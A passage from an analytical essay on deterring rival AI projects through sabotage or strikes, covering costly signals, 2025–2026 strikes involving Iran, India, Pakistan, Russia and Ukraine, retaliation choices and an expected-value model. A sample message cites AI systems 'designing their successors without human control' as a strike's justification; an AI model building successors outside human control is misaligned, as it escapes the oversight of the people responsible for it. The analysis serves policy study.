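A state planning a wider war would also claim to have limited aims, because a victim that believed the claim might not retaliate. In the 1990s, the political scientist James Fearon explained why some signals are still believable. A signal is informative if sending it is more damaging to a state with large aims than to one with limited aims. A government can accept the damage immediately, for example by giving up a military advantage, or it can expose itself to a penalty if it later breaks its word.

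Suppose a victim thinks its attacker is equally likely to have limited or unlimited aims. If 90% of attackers with limited aims and 80% of those with unlimited aims would issue a reassuring statement, hearing one raises the victim's estimate that the aims are limited from 50% to only 53%. If only 20% of attackers with unlimited aims would issue one, the estimate rises to 82%.

| Means | Why a victim might believe it | Why it might not |
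|---|---|---|
| Advance warning | The attacker gives up surprise, which a wider war would need | The attacker may be sure of getting through anyway |
| Choice of target | The attacker spares things it could easily have hit | It may be saving them for the next day |
| Timing | A strike right after the victim crosses a stated red line fits a narrow purpose | The red line may be a pretext |
| Weapon | A few conventional bombs cannot win a war | More may follow, and some missiles could be nuclear |
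| Official statement | A leader who breaks a public promise loses credibility | Leaders can usually find a reason to change course |
| Private message | It can include details the victim can check | Nobody else will know if the attacker breaks its word |
| Visible pause | The victim gains time to repair, disperse and retaliate | The attacker may need the time to reload |

The choice of target can be especially persuasive. An attacker planning a long air campaign normally destroys air defenses early to make later raids easier, so sparing them suggests that its aims are limited. But the United States probably could not send this signal with a bomber raid deep inside China, since it would have to attack Chinese radars and missile batteries to get there.

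### Iran, June 2025

On the night of June 21, 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, joining an Israeli air campaign. In his address that night, President Trump said the objective was to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but warned that "there are many targets left", according to Arab News' *Transcript of Trump's speech on US attack on Iranian nuclear sites* (2025). The next morning, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the strikes "intentionally limited" and said they were not about regime change. He added that Washington was sending Iran public and private messages, according to PBS's *Hegseth and Caine hold Pentagon news briefing after U.S. strikes* (2025). Trump wrote in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on United States Military Operations in Iran* (2025) that American forces had not targeted Iranian troops or other military facilities.

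These messages explained the aim and the limits fairly well. They were vaguer about what would end the attack, since Trump said only that Iran "must now make peace". He also undercut Hegseth within hours by asking on social media why there wouldn't be a regime change.

Iran answered on June 23 by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, a large American air base in Qatar. Iran's security council said the attack used as many missiles as the United States had used bombs and posed no threat to Qatar (The New Arab's *Iran fires missiles at US base in Qatar*). Rudaw reports that the United States had dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs and also fired Tomahawk missiles at a third site. Iran left the Tomahawks out of its count, so it could claim to have matched the American attack while firing fewer weapons.

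Iran had also warned the Americans of the attack. In his *Statement on Iran's Missile Strike on the Al Udeid Air Base* (2025), Trump thanked Iran for the "early notice" and called the attack "very weak", while Iranian state television called it "powerful". Hours later, Trump announced that Israel and Iran had agreed to a ceasefire, according to CBS News.

By giving a warning, Iran gave up most of the damage its missiles might have done, which made the signal more credible. The Pentagon later confirmed that one missile had hit the base. But Iran may have stopped there mainly because Israel had already wrecked much of its air defense and a longer war would have gone badly. Qatar, whose territory Iran had hit, told the United Nations that the attack was an "extremely dangerous escalation" (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *State of Qatar Sends Letter to UN Secretary-General, Security Council*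 (2025)).

An attacker trying to stop an AI project could copy only part of Iran's method. An hour's warning would let workers leave a data center but would not give their employer time to move 100,000 chips. But the attack would still have to destroy something valuable, whereas Iran's missiles did so little harm that both sides could dismiss them.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On May 7, 2025, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. In its first statement, India described the strikes as "focused, measured and non-escalatory in nature" and said they had hit no Pakistani military facilities, according to Vayu Aerospace's *Operation Sindoor*. India's foreign secretary added that the strikes were meant to deter and pre-empt further attacks on India, in remarks published by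 the Embassy of India in Bern (2025).

Pakistan called the strikes an act of war. India had shown restraint in the kind of target it chose, but some of the sites were in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, which India had not bombed since the 1971 war. Pakistan also reported dozens of civilian deaths. Its air force fought back that night, and India later admitted losing aircraft.

India had warned that it would respond to any attack on its military. The following night, Pakistan sent drones and missiles toward military targets in 15 places, according to the Indian government's *Pakistan's Bid to Escalate Negated* (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Pakistan denied this. India then attacked Pakistani air defenses, and by May 10 each country was striking the other's air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

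Rajiv Ghai, the Indian general in charge of military operations, called the days of air fighting "no less than a war". In the same briefing he again described India's actions as "non-escalatory", according to Outlook Business' *Indian Armed Forces Detail Operation Sindoor Precision Strikes in Joint Press Briefing*. Any attacker can say this, and the victim will judge for itself whether a strike is an escalation. India's decision to spare military sites was a better signal and may have helped keep the conflict short, though American diplomacy and fear of nuclear war may have helped too.

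### The return to war with Iran

The restraint of June 2025 lasted eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, despite weeks of talks meant to prevent a war (OPB's *Hegseth* (2026)). Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program. This time he promised to destroy its missile industry and navy, and told Iranians to "take over your government", according to CTV News' *Read U.S. President Trump's statement on Iran in full*. After the attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Hegseth said this was not a "regime-change war, but the regime sure did change", according to the U.S. Department of War.

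Iran responded on a much larger scale than in June. By the end of the first day, Qatar had detected 83 ballistic missiles and 12 drones. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Qatar Sends Identical Message to UN, UNSC Concerning Iranian Attack* (2026) that two of the missiles reached Al Udeid and one drone targeted an early-warning radar.

Hegseth's assurances in June 2025 were accurate about that operation, and he said that the United States could act again if necessary. But Iranian leaders could reasonably conclude that the limits applied to one raid and were little guide to American policy. The June exchange therefore suggests that signals can help stop fighting for a while, though it is poor evidence that a state will be safe after accepting a limited strike.

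Broken assurances also make later ones harder to believe. At talks in Pakistan after an April ceasefire, the Iranian side still distrusted Washington because of strikes during earlier negotiations (PBS's *Historic U.S. and Iran negotiations in Pakistan end without agreement*). In June 2026 the two presidents signed a memorandum promising not to start military operations against each other. Less than two weeks later, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated (Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). The two sides then agreed to stop the strikes (RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*), but heavy fighting resumed in July.

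### Why limits are harder to believe in a conflict over AI

A strike on an AI project has to be large to achieve much. Destroying one of five training sites, as in the earlier example, would be easier to present as limited, but the resulting 15-day delay might not be worth the risk. Destroying several at once would cause a longer delay but would look more like the start of a war.

The same buildings may also serve ordinary customers, so an attack meant to stop only one model would still damage the wider economy. Delaney warns that because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power, the victim may see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

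Even a precise strike would leave doubts about the motive. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, it already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it was not racing Iran to build one. A state that attacks a rival's AI project may be running a similar project itself and would then benefit from the delay, so the strike could look like part of its own bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. For the same reason, the victim would find it hard to trust the attacker's promise not to exploit its new lead.

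The attacker may also be unable to promise that it will strike only once. Trump justified the 2026 war partly by saying that Iran was rebuilding, and an AI developer would rebuild too. As research makes training more efficient, smaller data centers could do the same work, so the attacker's list of targets would grow. A promise to stop after one strike would be more reassuring if the attacker gave up the option of striking again, but the project might then recover within months.

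### A sample message

Suppose a state destroys one of a rival's five main training sites and, an hour later, sends a message in which it tries to include everything the rival needs to know.

| Sentence | How it looks to the victim |
|---|---|
| "We destroyed two computing halls at your northern site at 2 a.m." | Officials can check this, and it stops them from blaming another country. |
| "AI systems there had begun designing their successors without human control." | The developer may deny it. The attacker cannot prove it without exposing its spies. |
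| "We have attacked nothing else." | Radar and damage reports can partly confirm this within hours, but cannot rule out hidden access to power plants or military networks. |
| "We do not want to change your government or stop your ordinary use of AI." | An attacker with larger aims would say this too. The strike may also have shut down ordinary services. |
| "We will strike again only if this research resumes at any site." | This covers the whole country, and the attacker alone decides whether the research has resumed. |
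| "Admit inspectors to your four other sites within 30 days, and we will withdraw this threat." | The demand is clear, but inspectors could also collect targeting information. |
| "We have stopped the same research at home, and your inspectors may visit our laboratories tomorrow." | This would cost an attacker seeking dominance a great deal. The victim will still worry about secret laboratories. |
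| "Our forces will not attack for 72 hours while we wait for your reply." | The victim can see whether the attacks stop, but the attacker may be preparing the next one. |

The sentence about striking again is the hardest to improve. The victim has little reason to stop the research without it, but including it makes the victim live under a threat that it did not face the day before. The attacker could narrow the threat by naming a measurable trigger, such as training above a certain amount of computing power. However, it might then have to tolerate dangerous research that used less.

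The message would also have to match what the attacker's forces were doing. If the attacker's submarines left port or its bombers went on alert, even as a precaution, the victim would probably trust those movements more than the message. The attacker might therefore have to leave itself somewhat exposed to retaliation for the message to work.

### What could make limits more believable

A hotline would get the message to the right people quickly, but it cannot make them believe it. The heads of military operations in India and Pakistan had a hotline throughout the four days of fighting in May 2025, and they used it to arrange the ceasefire after both countries had decided they wanted one. A hotline also has to cover the right dispute. In June 2026, Iran and the United States agreed to set up a "de-confliction cell" for the fighting in Lebanon, according to 2 News (2026), but their own ceasefire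 broke down days later over attacks on ships elsewhere.

The United States and China have a new channel for AI incidents, but either side can refuse to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline would be most useful for conveying facts the victim could check immediately, such as where a missile was headed and that it was not nuclear.

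An attacker could more easily claim to oppose only intelligence recursion if both governments had already agreed on what counts as recursion and that ordinary services are off limits. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to coordinate so that nobody attacks data centers that only run consumer services. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed observation planes over their territory. But training and everyday services can look alike from the air, so a definition would do little without inspections or separate buildings for each.

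Inspections could also give an attack a clear end. The 2026 memorandum with Iran called for diluting its enriched uranium under international supervision, and inspectors can measure that dilution. No inspector can confirm that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, so an AI agreement would probably have to limit what the developer's chips do. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine a site's code and commands and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. Each government would have to trust that its rival had not tampered with the inspecting system. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a project together without destroying it, so the shutdown would be easy to reverse once the dispute ended.

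An attacker's offer to restrain its own program comes closest to Fearon's idea of a costly signal, because a state seeking dominance would have to give up what it wanted. Delaney thinks that China would probably provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. The attacker could instead accept a delay to match the one it had caused, much as Iran claimed to match the number of American bombs. If its strike delayed the victim by 15 days, it could halt its own training for at least 15 days and let the victim's inspectors watch. The strike would then give it no advantage in AI development, as long as the inspectors could find all of its large computing sites.

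An offer to pause means less from a state that is far behind. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI because it cannot otherwise compete, but Russia would give up very little by pausing. A leading state has more to offer and more reason to break the deal later. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its models' rules that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts Washington would accept such a restriction, and China would need a way to check that every American model had it.

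Such an offer would be easier to believe before a strike than after one. A government that had already paused its own recursion and opened its laboratories could show that it was asking its rival to accept the same limits. If it waited until after the strike, the victim might suspect it was offering restraint only to avoid retaliation.

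## Retaliation by the state that is attacked

A state that believes an attack on it was limited still has to decide how to respond. The attacker has to guess that response before attacking, because gaining a few months would not justify starting a war.

### The victim's choices

| Choice | What favors it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Absorb the attack | The loss is small, or nobody is sure who did it | The attacker concludes that it can safely attack again |
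| Harden and continue | The victim has spare sites, money and time to rebuild | The rival sees the new defenses as a bid for dominance and uses heavier weapons |
| Answer in kind | The attacker has AI data centers that the victim can reach | The attacker treats the answer as a new attack |
| Answer elsewhere | The attacker has little AI to lose but depends on something else | The conflict spreads to new places and targets |
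| Escalate | Leaders think the project decides their survival, or expect more strikes | General war, possibly nuclear |
| Negotiate | Both sides fear war more than losing the race | Concessions look like surrender and invite new demands |

A government can combine these responses, for example by negotiating while it moves chips to safer buildings. Delaney notes that a president who gave in would not have to admit it, because the United States could present a slowdown as its own decision about AI safety. But hawks might still call the slowdown weak and win the argument.

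The attacked state's best response depends partly on whether it was ahead in AI. A state with a comfortable lead can tolerate a three-month delay. If the attack erases a smaller lead, the state has a strong motive to retaliate in kind, because delaying the attacker by three months would restore that lead. A state that was already behind may prefer to bargain for limits on both projects, since it would probably lose an open race.

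The effect of an exchange of strikes also depends on how many data centers each country has to lose. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. If each country lost computing power equal to 10% of that total, the American advantage would grow from five to one to thirteen to one. Equal losses would therefore favor the United States, although its economy probably also depends more on its data centers. If each country lost the same proportion of its own computing power, the ratio would not change.

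Retaliating in kind is harder against a state with little AI. If Russia attacked an American AI project, American planners would find few Russian data centers worth destroying and would probably look for other targets. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing those rivals' best models.

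China's 2019 defense white paper repeats an old principle that China will not attack unless it is attacked, but will "surely counterattack" if it is. The principle does not specify what kind of counterattack.

### Russia and Ukraine trade strikes on data centers

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the clearest example of retaliation in kind. Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centers on September 23, 2026, and by October 8 it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026). Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) reports that Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites after a strike on September 25. A strike on another company the next day interrupted several television channels.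 Russia's Defense Ministry said the data centers processed intelligence for the Ukrainian military, and later posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox".

Overnight on October 7–8, Ukrainian drones set fire to a Yandex data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. Yandex is Russia's leading internet company, and the site housed two of its three supercomputers for training AI models, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov. The data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant with links to the defense industry, so at first it was unclear which of the two Ukraine had meant to hit. President Zelensky made clear that day that it was the data center. "They've been hitting our data centers and they still are. We hit back," he told journalists, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). He was also answering questions about Russian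 strikes that had just killed about 60 people in two Ukrainian towns.

The next night Ukraine hit Yandex's largest data center, in Kaluga. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) gives the site's design capacity as 63 megawatts, citing the company that made the drones. On October 10 Russia struck a data center in Odesa and a bank's facility in Kyiv. On October 11 Ukraine hit a third Yandex site, in Vladimir, which housed the remaining supercomputer, Galushkin. According to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), Ukraine struck an AI center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on October 14 and a data center serving the social network VKontakte on October 18. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the Sberbank site as still under construction, so that strike may have destroyed little working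 capacity.

Yandex had practiced for the loss of one of its six data centers, but Ukraine hit three within four days, and two of them shut down completely. The company's cloud business had about 64,000 customers, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). Yandex advised them not to rely only on switching between its own sites, and changed its terms of service so that it would not be liable for failures caused by drone strikes.

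The disruption reached people who had nothing to do with AI or the war. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes failures in the services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. One user whose savings were in Yandex's payment system complained of having no money for food. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis. Some Russian courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings.

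By November Yandex had restored most services. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity and that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex recovered about 97% of the affected cloud data and permanently lost the rest. *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company has since changed its default backup settings.

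Russia was still attacking data centers in December. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports that Russian drones hit one in Dnipro, which Russia says processed intelligence and satellite images for the Ukrainian military. Lenta.ru's *Удары России по Украине 2 декабря* (2026) lists logistics centers and a gas distribution hub among the other targets that night.

### How much AI computing Russia lost

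In early assessments of the damage, four specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered badly. They pointed out that its data centers cool their servers with outside air, so during a fire the fans can draw in soot, which conducts electricity and can short-circuit boards that the flames never reach. Cleaning could take months, and sanctions would make the Nvidia chips hard to replace.

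On October 26 Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The company knows the state of its machines better than outside specialists do, but it also has customers and investors to reassure. Even by its account, the computers were not yet back online, so Chervonenkis had been out of use for at least 18 days without damage to its chips.

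Moving the machines was possible partly because they were small. As Yandex described them in 2021, the three had fewer than 4,000 Nvidia chips in total, about a quarter of the number Meta used to train Llama 3. An American developer would have much more trouble finding a new site with enough power and cooling for 100,000 chips.

### What answering in kind achieved

Ukraine's retaliation did not stop the Russian strikes. Russia hit two more sites within days and another in December. The retaliation may still have prevented some strikes, but nobody outside the Russian military knows how many sites Russia would have hit without it. It did hurt Russia, and it gave Russian officials a reason to use scarce air defenses to protect data centers.

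Ukraine retaliated against the same type of target but on a larger scale. Several of the Ukrainian data centers were in ordinary office buildings, whereas the three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. Ukraine was also better prepared because it had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, while Russian policy requires companies to keep data at home. Russia therefore had more to lose and less of its data out of reach. The United States has allies that could host backup sites, which China mostly lacks, though chips abroad may also be easier to reach.

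Each side described its own strikes as a response to the other's. On October 15, President Putin said that Ukraine had "made the first move". The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) interprets this as a threat to retaliate for the Yandex strikes. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) finds it unclear whether he meant Ukrainian strikes on data centers or Russian ones. Russia had hit data centers two weeks before Ukraine did. But Ukraine had already bombed the warehouses of Russian online retailers, and in August the Kremlin promised to respond to those attacks with new strikes, according to Meduza's *Kremlin on Ukrainian strikes on Ozon warehouses* (2026). Ukraine could also point to earlier attacks, since Russia had spent years bombing its power grid.

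Like Iran's strikes in the Gulf, the exchange took place in an existing war, so it is weak evidence about whether retaliating in kind would keep a peacetime conflict limited. If the United States burned down a Chinese data center in response to an attack on one of its own, it could turn a single incident into a war.

### The chance that the United States would back down

Delaney has estimated how a confrontation between the United States and China might end by assigning probabilities to three premises. The first, at about 70%, is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. The second, at about 60%, is that if China expected this, it would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. The third, also at about 60%, is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these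 gives about a 25% chance that all three hold.

The same figures imply a 42% chance that China makes an attack of this kind and a 17% chance that the United States refuses to back down afterward. The United States could refuse without going to war, by moving its training underground or spreading it over more sites. But most of the danger of retaliation comes from the cases in which it refuses.

Delaney treats the three premises as "largely independent", but the multiplication doesn't require independence, because each later estimate already assumes that the earlier premises are true. The hard part is making those later estimates properly. Delaney acknowledges one connection between the premises, that China is less likely to attack if it expects strong retaliation.

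For example, suppose that China fears disempowerment and that the United States is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to back down. China can partly tell which, so it attacks 80% of the time when the United States is willing and 40% of the time when it is not. Overall, China attacks 60% of the time, as in Delaney's estimate. The United States backs down after two-thirds of those attacks, because China attacks more often when the United States is willing to do so. A forecaster who overlooked this and used 50% for the last step would get a total of 21% instead of 28%. If China often misjudged American intentions, the difference would be smaller.

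The calculation also leaves out the case in which deterrence works best. If Washington expected an attack and decided not to race, China would have no reason to attack. The second premise would then be false, even though the threat had worked. The true chance that the threat of sabotage slows American AI could therefore be higher than 25%.

### Why an attacker might skip rungs

A simple model shows how the fear of retaliation affects the choice of weapon. An attack is worth its cost if

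*p* × *D* × *V* > *q* × *W*

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *D* is the delay in months, *V* is the value to the attacker of each month of delay, *q* is the chance that the attack leads to war, and *W* is the cost of that war. The numbers below are invented, with *W* set at 200. The last two columns show the expected benefit minus the expected cost.

| Attack | *p* | *D* | *q* | Net value if *V* = 1 | Net value if *V* = 3 |
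|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Open cyberattack | 0.6 | 2 | 0.01 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Physical strike | 0.8 | 12 | 0.1 | −10.4 | 8.8 |

If a month of delay is worth 1, only covert sabotage has a net benefit. A strike would gain 9.6 on average, but its 10% chance of war adds an expected loss of 20. If a month is worth 3, the strike's average gain rises to 28.8 while the expected loss from war stays at 20, so the strike becomes by far the best choice.

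With these numbers, the attacker switches from sabotage to a strike when *V* passes about 2.2, and an open cyberattack is not the best option at any value of *V*. A government that grew steadily more afraid of a rival's project would go straight from the second rung of Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder to the fourth. The victim would get no intermediate warning, although giving such warnings is one of the ladder's main purposes.

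The victim can change the result by making retaliation more likely. At *V* = 3, raising the strike's chance of war from 10% to 14% is enough to make sabotage the better choice again. Delaney suggests that Americans who prefer racing should therefore want their government to commit credibly to severe retaliation. But a more fearful attacker is harder to deter, and at *V* = 10 the chance of war would have to reach about 46% before the attacker preferred sabotage. If the commitment failed to deter a strike, the victim would have to choose between starting a war and admitting that it had bluffed.

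The case for skipping rungs also assumes that sabotage works only once. At *V* = 3, seven rounds of sabotage with the same odds would be worth 9.1, slightly more than the strike. An attacker with enough time might therefore keep using quiet methods while they worked. A strike would become more tempting if the victim learned to block those methods, or if an intelligence recursion left too little time for seven attempts.

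The model leaves out a lot, including how far behind the attacker is. Leaders who think they face conquest may not calculate expected values at all.

### Whether threats or the race cause the danger

The formula should count only the risk of war that an attack adds. Suppose leaving the rival's project alone would carry a 6% chance of war, and a strike would raise it to 10%. The strike then adds only four percentage points, so the expected loss it adds is 8 instead of 20. The strike would be worth making even at *V* = 1, and would be better than sabotage.

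The dispute between MAIM's supporters and its critics at RAND, who fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence, stems from a disagreement about this background risk. Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this confuses self-defense with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally. They argue that rational states racing to superintelligence will inevitably escalate unless they cooperate, and that MAIM is only meant to make the escalation more orderly.

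Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the fear comes from the race. But if the race is as dangerous as they believe, the model suggests that an attacker has less to lose by going directly to a physical strike. Their belief about the danger therefore weakens the case that a conflict would escalate slowly, even though it also excuses the threat of sabotage.

Calling an attack self-defense would also do little to settle the dispute between the two governments. An American president would not accept that US companies had committed an act of war by building a commercial product. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science published in English in 2005, distinguishes a political "first shot" from a tactical one. In its account, a country that violates another's sovereignty has fired the political first shot, which entitles the other to shoot first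 on the battlefield. The passage is not about AI, but a Chinese official could extend the reasoning to an American bid for superintelligence, and an American official could do the same for a Chinese bid.

A published threat can also add danger, because the rival may prepare to retaliate as soon as it reads the threat, and the state that made it may feel obliged to carry it out. Delaney wrote in 2025 that physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects were far outside the accepted rules of international conduct. If that norm was strong, strategists who openly discussed such attacks risked weakening it. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all bombed data centers within eight months, for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. These attacks suggest that the norm is weaker than Delaney thought, at least during a war.
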